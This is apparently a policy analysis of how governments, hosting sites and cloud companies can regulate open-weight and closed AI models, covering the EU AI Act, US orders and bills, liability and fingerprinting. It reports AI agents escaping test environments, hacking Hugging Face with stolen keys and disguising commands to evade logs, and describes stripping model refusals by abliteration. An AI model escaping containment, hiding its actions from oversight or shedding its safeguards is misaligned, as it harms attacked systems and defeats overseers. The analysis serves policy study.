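If the Commission had ordered Z.ai to recall GLM-5.3 a month after publication, Z.ai could have taken down its download page, stopped its own service in Europe and asked other hosting sites to delete their copies. Large European companies would probably have stopped using the model, and new users would have found it harder to get. But if 100,000 copies existed and the order removed 99% of them, 1,000 would remain, and any of their owners could post the model again.

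People who want to misuse a model have little reason to obey a recall. A recall works better when the fault harms the users themselves. If an agent built on a released model sometimes deleted its owner's files, most businesses would want to follow a public order to replace it. The developer could offer a repaired version at the same time.

A government can undo an order restricting a closed model if the order proves mistaken. In June 2026, the US government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It lifted the restrictions later that month, and Anthropic restored both models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Customers lost access for a time, but neither the order nor its reversal required anyone to track down copies.

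### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web, citing Euronews, reported in October that the Commission had asked both companies how they contained and tested their models.

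The companies may argue that the Act doesn't apply to these tests. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and The Next Web reported that some lawyers think this puts the incidents outside the Commission's authority. OpenAI did not plan to release several of the models involved in the Hugging Face break-in, which supports that view.

There are two good arguments on the other side. First, the exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents attacked a real company's servers, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. Second, Roll Call describes the attacker as a combination of OpenAI's GPT and an unreleased model. If any of the models was already on the market in the EU, the Commission could argue that OpenAI had a continuing duty to manage that model's risks.

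The dispute also matters for developers of open-weight models. If everything before publication counts as exempt research, the Commission could gain most of its powers over a model only when a recall could no longer remove it. The duty to give notice of models that reach the compute threshold would provide some warning, but not about dangerous models trained with less compute.

### The United States: from monitoring to voluntary tests

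In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, advised the government not to restrict open weights for now. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out in future. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence about the risks and be ready to act if they grew. President Biden had requested the report in a 2023 order on AI, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025.

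On 2 June 2026, Trump signed a new order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of models' hacking abilities to decide which are "covered frontier models". Developers can then volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before they share such a model with other trusted partners. The section on testing does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval for publishing a model. Because the test covers hacking, a model that was dangerous only in biology would not necessarily qualify.

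The review period was a compromise. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, reports that a rejected draft from May allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials had wanted 14. According to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026), Senator Josh Hawley called for a compulsory programme run by the Energy Department instead of voluntary reviews. He and Senator Richard Blumenthal had already proposed such a programme in a bill.

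Officials presented the detailed testing framework to companies on 4 August. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that it covered only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and did not clearly define either condition. During the review, developers were to limit their own employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and log who used it. Officials asked for versions as close to the finished product as possible. The framework stated that nothing in it restricted open models once they were released.

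This means the government reviews models that their developers could withdraw later, but not models that can't be withdrawn. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026), an opinion article, defends the exemption by arguing that open and closed models have different life cycles and security properties, and that treating them identically would create paperwork without protecting people equally. That is a good argument against making the developer of an open-weight model promise to monitor its users, but a weaker one against testing before release, when the developer has just as much control over an open-weight model as over a closed one.

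Officials told companies at the same meeting that they might include open-weight models in the framework after all, according to *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026). Nine days later, *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (PYMNTS, 2026) cited a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to add open models once they matched the leading closed ones. The White House still hadn't published the rules in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so the public couldn't check them.

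### Bills to block releases or require an off switch

A group of senators is considering compulsory rules. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), published in September, summarised a Reuters report on a draft by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that companies were taking reasonable steps.

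The senators had not published a text, so it was unclear whether the draft would cover open-weight models. They disagreed about who should run the tests. The draft would override state AI laws. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than a dozen other groups asked the Senate for binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to go further. The talks had stalled by the end of the month. In *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, Everett and Gold (2026) quoted Cruz as saying that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election.

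In the U.S. House of Representatives, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July. It would require companies to maintain the ability to stop a model, cut off users and suspend suspicious accounts. It would initially apply to AI systems whose computing power cost more than $100 million, and to companies that offer those systems through a hosted service or similar channel and earn at least $500 million a year from them. Companies would have 15 days to report a serious incident.

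After certain incidents, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down its model. These incidents include unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage, and an agent pursuing a goal its developer or operator did not intend. The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. Ignoring an order could cost it up to $20 million a day.

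The bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face break-in began in a structured test but spread well beyond OpenAI's test environment, so OpenAI and the government could disagree about whether the exclusion applied. Lawmakers could settle this by specifying that the exclusion ends when an agent reaches a system its tester has no permission to use.

Lieu says the bill as written would not affect open-weight models. In the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), he calls them "a difficult problem" because users can change a model however they want after its release. On a plain reading, however, the bill could cover a large cloud company that earned enough from running an open-weight model for customers. The company could stop that service, but customers who had downloaded the weights could keep using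 the model. The department could also revise the definitions each year, taking into account how companies make weights available.

The table shows what each US measure would mean for open-weight models.

| Measure | Effect on open-weight releases | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| NTIA advice, July 2024 | Recommended monitoring without restrictions | Advice only; Trump rescinded the order behind it in January 2025 |
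| Executive order, June 2026 | Sets up voluntary reviews and authorises no compulsory licence | In force |
| Testing framework, August 2026 | Excluded open models at first; officials considered adding them | In place but unpublished as of September |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Undecided | Talks stalled on 29 September |
| House "kill switch" bill, July 2026 | None on private copies | Introduced and sent to committee |

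Neither congressional proposal is law. Any bill that has not passed both chambers when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### Objections to controlling releases

Critics of national rules point out that the strongest open-weight models come from China. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, scored below Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on Raschka's general index. If the US government had blocked Ergo in December 2026, attackers could still have downloaded Kimi, and American businesses would have had one more reason to use a Chinese model. The testing framework has the same problem with Chinese models. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

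A national rule can still matter when it delays the strongest available model. If China had blocked only GLM-5.3, defenders might have gained up to about two months to repair software before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out. The EU can also put pressure on foreign developers that want European customers, though developers with no business in Europe have less to lose. Some developers may delay releases voluntarily, as Z.ai did. Özcan and colleagues also raise the possibility that China's government will restrict open releases to protect its strategic interests.

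Another objection is that licensing favours large firms, which can afford lawyers and testers. Unpublished rules make this worse. In August, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported critics' warning that the US government might be quietly deciding who gets a head start. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) notes that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A coalition from the left and right wanted the framework published.

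Governments can reduce this advantage by publishing their rules and exempting small firms and weaker models. Testing also costs little compared with developing a leading model. Epoch AI spent around $200,000 testing GLM-5.3 against two web browsers, which is 0.1% of a $200 million development budget. A full set of tests would cost more, and even $200,000 could be too much for a university or a start-up that fine-tunes an existing model. The government could pay for those tests or run them itself, as CAISI already does for published models.

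The hardest objection to answer is that tests miss later improvements. Z.ai raised its models' score on ExploitBench by 30 points in ten weeks through further training, and a better scaffold or newly published research could add more. Testers can allow for this by fine-tuning the model as much as they can and leaving a margin for any gains they missed.

But a large margin would block many useful models. Suppose a regulator considers a score of 50% on ExploitBench dangerous and leaves a margin of 30 points to cover a gain like Z.ai's. It would then reject every model that scored above 20%. That rule would have blocked GLM-5.3, but also GLM-5.2, which scored 24.4% and helped Hugging Face investigate the July break-in.

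## Duties on those who modify and deploy agents

Testing a model before release cannot catch faults added later. Suppose a software firm downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it on old job applications. Another firm builds the fine-tuned model into a recruiting agent that reads applications, writes to candidates and books interviews. An employer deploys the agent, and a manager asks it for a shortlist. If the agent rejects everyone over 50, the cause could be the original model, the old applications, the agent's instructions, the employer's failure to check the results or the manager's request.

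### Who knows what, and who can act on it

| Party | What it usually knows | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The original training data and test results | The weights and their refusals, until release |
| Modifier | The new training data and the reason for the change | The weights of its own copy |
| Builder of the agent | The tools, instructions and default permissions | What the agent can reach, when it asks for approval and what it records |
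| Deployer | The accounts, the staff and the people affected | The permissions, the supervision and whether the agent runs at all |
| User | The purpose of a particular request | The request, and sometimes the final approval |

Dries Buytaert, founder of the open-source web software Drupal, argues in *Responsibility follows control* (2026) that each party should answer for the choices it controls. Buytaert compares this with road safety, where manufacturers certify their cars, drivers pass a test, and in many American states a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk person who later causes harm.

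The party that controls an agent often lacks the knowledge to use that control well. The employer can switch the recruiting agent off but can't see what data the model was trained on. The developer knows the model best but has never heard of the employer. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) examine how the EU's AI Act handles this problem and warn against passing responsibility to people who lack practical control, as some American software companies have done with their customers.

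*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes three broad options for regulators. They can regulate modifiers directly, make original developers guard against later changes, or rely on voluntary guidance and existing liability law. Williams and colleagues expect rules for original developers to be necessary, because these companies are few and well funded. They would regulate modifiers only where modifiers could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

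That order suits closed models better than open ones. Once the weights are public, anyone from a bank to a teenager can modify them, and the original developer can't control who does, so any later duty has to fall on the modifier.

### The one-third rule

The AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models on the provider, the company that puts a model on the market, but does not specify when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version. The European Commission (2025) said in its July guidelines that a modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its "indicative criterion" is whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

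Training computation is usually estimated as 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't change the number of parameters, so the rule's threshold is in effect a third of the number of tokens the original developer trained on. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be 5.2 trillion tokens.

A modifier who doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it uses a fixed one instead. For a model with systemic risk, this is a third of 10^25 operations. Suppose somebody fine-tunes such a model, which uses 40 billion parameters per token, on 100 million tokens:

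6 × (40 × 10^9) × (100 × 10^6) = 2.4 × 10^19 operations

This is about 1/140,000 of the 3.3 × 10^24 limit. The fixed limit for other general-purpose models is 100 times lower, and the same job would still be only about 1/1,400 of it.

| Change | New training as a share of the original training | More than a third? |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing the internal direction that controls refusals | None | No |
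| Adding tools, documents or a new scaffold | None | No |
| Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on 100 million tokens | 0.0006% | No |
| The longest fine-tuning attack by O'Brien and colleagues | 0.05% | No |
| Further training on the scale of OpenAI's o1 | About 67% | Yes |

The last row uses an estimate, cited in Hacker and Holweg's *The regulation of fine-tuning*, that training after the first stage may have made up 40% of o1's total training. A wealthy company that greatly extends a model's abilities could therefore cross the threshold, but someone who only removes its refusals will not.

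The European Commission deliberately set a high threshold for treating modifiers as providers. According to its *General FAQ*, modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances", so that most businesses can adapt models without new paperwork. According to the guidelines, few modifications may meet the criterion today, and it is "primarily forward-looking". A modifier who becomes a provider has to document only the change and the new training data. However, if the original model posed a systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new one does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission, test the model and reduce its risks.

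The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission has also left itself room to change its approach. The law firm Mayer Brown's July update, *EU AI Act News* (2026), gives conflicting 2026 dates for guidelines on general-purpose models but mentions no change to the one-third rule.

A lower percentage would not solve the problem. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) proposes counting fine-tuning towards the legal thresholds once it exceeds 15% of the original training. The 100-million-token job on Llama would still be more than 23,000 times too small to count. A limit low enough to cover it would also cover a hospital training a model on its discharge letters, but not changes that need no training.

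The fixed limits depend on thresholds that critics already consider outdated. The research centre CERRE (2025) warned that computation may quickly become a poor guide to risk. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the 10^25 threshold, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. A higher threshold would fit the newest models better but would also raise the fixed limit for modifiers.

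### Judging a change by its effect or purpose

Hacker and Holweg describe the gap this leaves. An organisation could take a model with systemic risk and fine-tune it on hate speech. If the fine-tuning used too little computation to make the organisation a provider, nobody would have to assess the new model's risks, since the original developer did not make the change.

One proposal would keep the one-third rule but add "consequence scanning". Before using a modified model, the modifier would assess how the change could cause harm, how likely and severe the harm would be, and whether anyone would notice it. A modifier who found a major new risk would become a provider, however little computation the change took. Connecting a model to an ordinary company archive would usually pass the scan, but connecting it to a nuclear regulator's files probably would not. Altering the weights to disable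 refusals would normally count as a substantial change.

This fits the danger much better than counting operations, but it is harder to enforce. Hacker and Holweg rejected a stricter version, in which every modifier would have to prove by testing that the risk had not grown, partly because small firms may lack the skills. Their own version still relies on modifiers to examine themselves honestly. A firm that weakened its model's refusals by accident might discover this in a scan, but someone who removed them deliberately has no reason to report it.

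Regulators could measure for themselves how much a modification changes a model. The Commission's Joint Research Centre has examined two approaches: comparing the abilities or individual answers of the original and modified models, and using proxies such as the amount of computation or data. It found it difficult to say how large a difference makes a new model, and called for experiments linking the proxies to actual behaviour. Any comparison would have to include harmful requests, because a model that has lost only its refusals may score nearly as well as before in mathematics and coding.

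The AI Act already assigns duties for complete AI systems based on their purpose. Hacker and Holweg argue that a personnel department that uses a general chatbot to screen a few candidates becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if staff check every result. Under draft guidelines from May 2026, the maker of a general-purpose system can't avoid the high-risk category with a disclaimer alone if its other materials show that high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable.

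A 2026 amendment helps with the knowledge problem by requiring the original provider to supply documentation, explain known faults and give access for testing when a customer turns its system to a high-risk purpose. The provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating in advance that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk use. Rules based on a system's purpose work reasonably well for recruitment, where employers advertise jobs and rejected candidates can complain, but they do little about hacking because hackers don't declare their purpose.

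### Supervising an agent that takes thousands of steps

The Act's main duties on deployers apply only to high-risk systems. These include both safety components of certain products and systems for use in eight areas, such as education, employment and justice. An agent that writes software or runs an online shop may fall outside these categories, even if it can spend large sums. People who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes are not deployers under the Act.

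Lawmakers postponed the duties for employment and similar uses to 2 December 2027, and those for safety components to 2 August 2028. From the 2027 date, an employer that uses a recruiting agent must assign competent people to oversee it, monitor it according to its provider's instructions, keep its automatic logs for at least six months and tell candidates that it is in use. Data protection and discrimination law already apply.

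Gardhouse and colleagues show that such duties are awkward to apply to agents. In one experiment they cite, Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. The agent found suppliers and identified drinks that staff wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to anyone who pressed for them. An improved version later ran a machine at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish.

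A single discount can be good business, so a check on individual actions might have found nothing wrong until the losses added up. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to ensure "accuracy", which assumes that somebody can mark each output right or wrong. That is possible when a system recognises objects in photographs. Gardhouse and colleagues contrast this case with an agent that allocates scarce housing aid, where efficiency, fairness and local priorities conflict and no single answer is clearly correct.

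Some deployers must also assess how a system will affect people's fundamental rights before they start using it. This duty covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or certain kinds of insurance. A private employer with a recruiting agent would not normally have to do this assessment. Deployers covered by the duty must update their assessment when circumstances change, but an agent's memory files may alter its behavior without anyone deciding that something has changed.

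Supervisors often don't have time to check every step an agent takes. If the recruiting agent takes 50 steps for each of 200 applicants, checking each step for ten seconds would take about 28 hours. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, argue that constant requests for approval also lead people to approve without thinking. They would focus human attention on actions that are hard to reverse or that affect outsiders, and require approval before those actions happen. The recruiting agent, for example, could read and summarise freely, but a person would have to confirm each rejection. A regulator could write this requirement into a rule more easily than a general duty of oversight, and an inspector could verify it by checking the agent's settings.

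### Who pays for the harm

Liability law can apply to a deployer even if its agent isn't high-risk. In a negligence claim, the injured person has to show that somebody failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. An employer that gave an untested agent access to the payroll might lose such a case. Under strict liability, the injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness. If the claim is about a product, they only have to show that a defect caused the damage.

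The EU's revised Product Liability Directive imposes strict liability on manufacturers and explicitly covers software, including AI. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts will be able to order companies to disclose evidence, and in some situations will presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm. Both changes help victims who cannot inspect a model themselves.

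The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who posts a modified model for free would therefore normally be safe from such a claim, while a company that builds the same model into a paid product could be liable for its defects. The law is less clear when a company gives away a model's weights and also sells access to it, as Z.ai does. A court would have to decide whether the free release was part of the company's commercial activity.

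A firm that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then puts it on the market, becomes a manufacturer. Hacker and Holweg want the AI Act and the directive to use the same definition of a substantial modification. Under a shared definition, a firm that sold a model after removing its refusals could escape both sets of duties if courts adopted the one-third rule, but would probably face both if they adopted consequence scanning.

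The new manufacturer can avoid liability for a defect in a part it did not change, so the parties will argue about where a fault began. Open weights make this easier to settle because investigators can run the original and modified models on the same requests and see whether the fault appears in both. With a closed model, the developer may have withdrawn the old version.

Hacker and Holweg note that original developers may also be liable if they fail to guard against foreseeable alteration and misuse. A developer that releases open weights could hardly argue that it did not foresee people removing the model's refusals. But the victim would still have to show that the release caused the injury, and the developer could reply that the attacker would otherwise have used another model.

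The directive also covers only death and injury, damage to consumers' property, and the loss or corruption of their data. The candidates whom the recruiting agent rejected because of their age would have to rely on discrimination law, and a business that lost money would have to claim for breach of contract or negligence. A proposed AI Liability Directive would have made negligence claims under national law easier to prove, but the Commission withdrew it.

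Liability only encourages care if the person responsible can be found and can pay. A rough formula is

expected bill = chance of harm × chance that a claim succeeds × the smaller of the damage and the firm's assets

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of causing $10 million of damage, half of all claims succeed, and the deployer has only $1 million to pay them. The expected damage is $100,000, but the deployer can expect to pay only $5,000, so a purely selfish deployer would not spend $10,000 on a precaution that removed the danger.

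Compulsory insurance could narrow this gap. In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) suggest basing premiums on how rigidly an agent holds its preferences, how independently it works and how persistently it pursues its goals. They would measure these traits from the model's internal activity and limit them in sensitive fields. The method is untested, and anyone running downloaded weights could strengthen these traits after the insurer's inspection.

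### Agents that identify themselves

All these duties depend on being able to identify who is responsible for an agent. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has required providers of newly marketed systems to ensure people know when they are dealing with AI. Under the Commission's guidelines, an agent must also disclose on whose behalf it is acting, according to Mayer Brown. It must do so by default if contact with people is reasonably likely.

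A written disclosure is easy to fake, and a secret digital key would be a stronger identifier. A trusted organisation would check who the deployer was and issue a key for the agent, which would use it to sign its requests. A website could then verify the signature and look up who was responsible. The organisation could cancel the key if the agent misbehaved. A valid signature would prove that the agent had the key, but not that the registered deployer was still in control. OpenAI's agents used other people's keys in the Hugging Face break-in, so theft is a realistic way to defeat the system.

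Deploying an agent without an identifier is even easier. Someone running GLM-5.3 at home can delete the disclosure and make the agent's traffic look like traffic from a person's browser. Websites could turn away visitors without a valid pass, but people would then have to prove that they are human or give up some privacy.

Identifiers, logs and reporting duties bind people who obey the law far more than people who intend harm. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, made this point about open models in general, noting that oversight depends on users being transparent and that malicious users will not be. The measures still help with accidents. If a travel company's agent mistakenly cancels thousands of bookings, hotels need to know whom to call, and the company has good reason to want them to call.

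### Logs and incident reports

A log of an agent's actions can show which tool it used, when, and with whose permission. To find out how well developers provide for this, Shi and DiFranzo searched 63 public documents about agents, 46 of them research papers, for the features needed to trace, stop and correct an action.

| Feature | Documents that clearly showed it, out of 63 |
|---|---|
| Control of the agent's access to tools | 40 |
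| Records of its actions | 37 |
| Points where a person or rule can stop it | 6 |
| An independent check of the result | 4 |
| A way to undo or repair the damage | 2 |
| A way for affected people to challenge it | 1 |

Shi and DiFranzo chose documents that described their systems in detail, so the sample is not representative, and companies may have controls they don't publish. Even so, developers in the sample describe how to record an agent's actions far more often than how to correct them. If an agent cancels a passenger's booking, a log that only the agent's operator can read does not help the passenger.

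Logs also fail in simpler ways. Whoever runs the computer can switch them off or edit them, unless the software sends a copy to someone else. An agent may disguise its commands, as some of OpenAI's did in July.

Incident reports are supposed to bring such cases to a regulator's attention. Providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Commission counts major cyberattacks involving the model as serious incidents, along with a model copying its own weights out of the company's systems. But the developer of an open-weight model may learn about such an event only from the news.

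The Act doesn't require modifiers to tell the original provider what they have changed. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), guidance from the law firm Orrick, therefore advises providers to write reporting duties and audit rights into their contracts. That can work with a known business customer, but not with somebody who downloaded the weights anonymously. When the high-risk rules begin, deployers will have to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems, which should help in hospitals and personnel departments. The requirement won't cover most other agents.

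### Tracing a modified model to its parent

Investigators who obtain a model's weights can try to work out which model it was derived from, even if someone has renamed it. Fingerprinting methods look for features that survive modification. In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) asked models 250 fixed factual questions and converted the activity in their later layers into lists of likely words. To compare two models, they divided the number of words on both lists by the number on at least one. The score ranges from 0 for lists with no words in common to 1 for identical lists.

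| Pair of models | Similarity |
|---|---|
| A model and its 8-bit copy | 0.92 |
| A model and its 4-bit copy | 0.82 to 0.85 |
| The most similar pair of different models | 0.81 |
| Models trained separately on the same data | 0.48 |
| Fine-tuned models with the same base model | 0.39 |
| Models with no documented relationship | 0.22 |

The method easily recognises an 8-bit copy, but a 4-bit copy can score only 0.01 more than two different models. Models that shared training data but no weights were more alike than models fine-tuned from the same base, so a high score does not prove descent. Wu and colleagues also tested the method on the five models that DeepSeek made by distilling R1 into other companies' models. The true parent ranked first among the candidates once and second four times (an average rank of 1.8), which is good enough to suggest a lead but not to justify a fine.

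Other fingerprinting methods hold up better after fine-tuning. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports that a new fingerprint gave similarity scores close to 1 for every fine-tuned model tested, while scores from fingerprints based directly on the weights fell clearly for some of them. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) tested a fingerprint based on the pattern of activity behind a model's refusals, using seven base models and 76 derivatives. It held up best after quantisation, followed by LoRA, full fine-tuning and merging, but pruning and distillation weakened it considerably. People who strip a model's safeguards often erase this pattern, so the method may be least dependable for those models, which regulators most want to trace.

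These tests mostly involved changes that people make for ordinary reasons. Someone trying to disguise a model could look for what the fingerprint measures and alter it. The UK AI Security Institute judges that people can get around methods for tracing models "with some effort", but still considers them useful, much like fingerprints in a criminal investigation. It thinks the main obstacle is getting the sites that distribute models to adopt the methods.

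A reliable match would help a business check whether a supplier's supposedly original model is a modified one, and look up what testers found in the parent model. It would help much less in investigating an attack, because the investigator would first need the attacker's weights, which are normally on a private machine. Even a perfect match with GLM-5.3 would only trace the model to a file that has been downloaded hundreds of thousands of times, and wouldn't show who modified it.

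## Hosting sites, cloud providers and export controls

Most people who want to run GLM-5.3 download it from a large hosting site, and those without a powerful computer rent one from a cloud company. Regulators can't visit every user, but they can set rules for these companies. Governments can also use export law to control what people send abroad. These measures work only while the model or its user depends on a company that a government can regulate.

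### Removing models from a hosting site

Hugging Face's content policy forbids models designed to disrupt computer systems, gain unauthorised access or produce malicious code. Stokel-Walker points out that a model that does not refuse requests was not necessarily designed for any of these purposes, so the company has to decide when an unrestricted model counts as an attack tool.

In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 with a name ending in "abliterated for offensive cyber". Abliteration means erasing the internal direction that controls a model's refusals. More than a month later, the same uploader still offered another abliterated GLM-5.3 and an unrestricted version of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Other developers described their GLM-5.3 derivative on its page as built for offensive cybersecurity and claimed it had produced working ransomware and keystroke loggers. Hugging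 Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

If the company acts mainly on names and descriptions, uploaders can avoid removal by choosing less conspicuous ones. The label is also weak evidence of what users intend, since security firms attack their clients' networks under contract to find weaknesses. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular program for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that the process simply "turns a model into an answering machine". Andrew Arditi, whose research made the technique possible, is torn about whether hosting sites should allow such models.

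Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but sees a difference between that and offering the altered model to everyone. When a hosting site deletes such a model, it mostly affects people who would not have gone to that trouble. Suppose an altered model gets 300 downloads a day and the site deletes it after 20 days, when about 6,000 copies have been downloaded. If 80% of later visitors give up when they can't find it, the deletion prevents 240 downloads a day, but the 60 who keep looking are probably the most determined.

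Those visitors can try another hosting site or get the files directly from someone who has them. They may not even need the altered model, because anyone with the original weights could make the change themselves if they had the direction that controls refusals. In a model that represents each token with 8,192 numbers, that direction is also a list of 8,192 numbers. At two bytes each, the list takes up 16 kilobytes, less than a typical photograph. A site that deletes the altered versions but keeps the original therefore still supplies almost everything a user needs.

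Deleting the original as well would be more effective, but it would take the model away from businesses, researchers and defenders. A site could instead require people to prove their identity before downloading the riskiest versions. The uploader's remaining GLM-5.3 model already requires users to accept conditions first, though that is a much weaker check. A site can also block exact copies of files it has removed, but changing a single weight produces a different file that the block would miss. To catch near-copies, it would need the less certain fingerprinting methods that investigators use to trace a model's parent.

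### What a cloud company can see

A cloud company that runs a model for its customers can read their requests and refuse them. It sees much less when it rents out a machine on which customers install their own model and scaffold. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), an article on the law and economics site Truth on the Market, argues that firms providing access to models are often best placed to deal with misuse. The argument is more convincing for companies that run the model than for those that only rent out machines.

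A cloud provider knows who opened an account, how they paid, which chips they use and for how long. It can also measure how much data a rented machine sends and where the data goes. But it usually can't tell whether the chips are running GLM-5.3 or an ordinary scientific program. Customers can encrypt their files, and some modern chips can also shield data from the provider while a program is running.

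A cloud provider is more likely to notice an attack than the model behind it. A machine that tries passwords on thousands of servers produces unusual traffic, and the victims can report its address. The provider can then switch off the machine, which the model's developer could not do. An agent that sends a few hundred fraudulent invoices is harder to spot because its traffic looks like that of office software.

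Identity checks help investigators find the person using a rented machine, and may deter people who don't want to be found. They work less well against stolen accounts, front companies and resellers. A rule that covered only very large customers would also miss most attackers, because renting an eight-chip server that can hold GLM-5.3 would cost roughly $550 to $1,150 a day, an ordinary bill for a small software company.

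The United States has few general rules requiring cloud providers to identify their customers. Sanctions already prohibit American companies from providing certain cloud services to Russia, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, so providers have to know something about their customers. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of all foreign customers and report some large training runs, but it had not finalised the rule by mid-2025. The EU's AI Act also does not require cloud companies to identify everyone who rents a machine.

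In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over the internet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) explains that renting chips remotely has become one of the easiest ways to get around limits on shipping them, and that the bill would require more identity checks. The bill was not yet law in June, and even if it becomes law, it will not cover Americans who rent American servers to attack other Americans.

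People who run models on their own hardware avoid these checks altogether, and so does a worm that runs its model on captured machines. But most of these people have innocent reasons. *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026) recommends that companies' security teams run models this way.

### Why published weights escape export law

Besides physical goods, American export rules cover software and unpublished technical information, including when someone sends them over the internet. But they generally exempt material that its owner has made publicly available. Once anyone can download a file, requiring a licence to send it abroad mostly burdens people who obey the law, while foreign buyers can get it anyway.

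In January 2025 the Biden administration applied export controls to model weights for the first time. Its AI Diffusion Rule required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations, but exempted published weights. A company might therefore have needed a licence to send such a model to one foreign customer, but not to upload the same file for anyone in the world to download. The Commerce Department argued that, at the time, the benefits of open models outweighed their risks.

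The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, since there would be little reason to steal a model when a better one was freely available. Every strong open release could therefore have exempted more closed models. Llama 3.1 405B was already below the threshold. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it.

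A government that wanted to control open weights would have to act before their release, and in the United States it could face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing system should protect free speech. An article in Just Security argues that controls would require developers to check who was downloading their models, which would destroy open access and do little about domestic misuse.

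### The order that shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The government had more success with closed models, though it cut off far more people than it had named. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on 12 June 2026. From then on, the company needed a licence to let any "foreign person" anywhere in the world use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026) reports on the letter, and 凤凰网科技's *美商务部长警告信曝光* (2026) adds that Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

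The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign staff and foreign nationals living in the United States, unless they were permanent residents. The company had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

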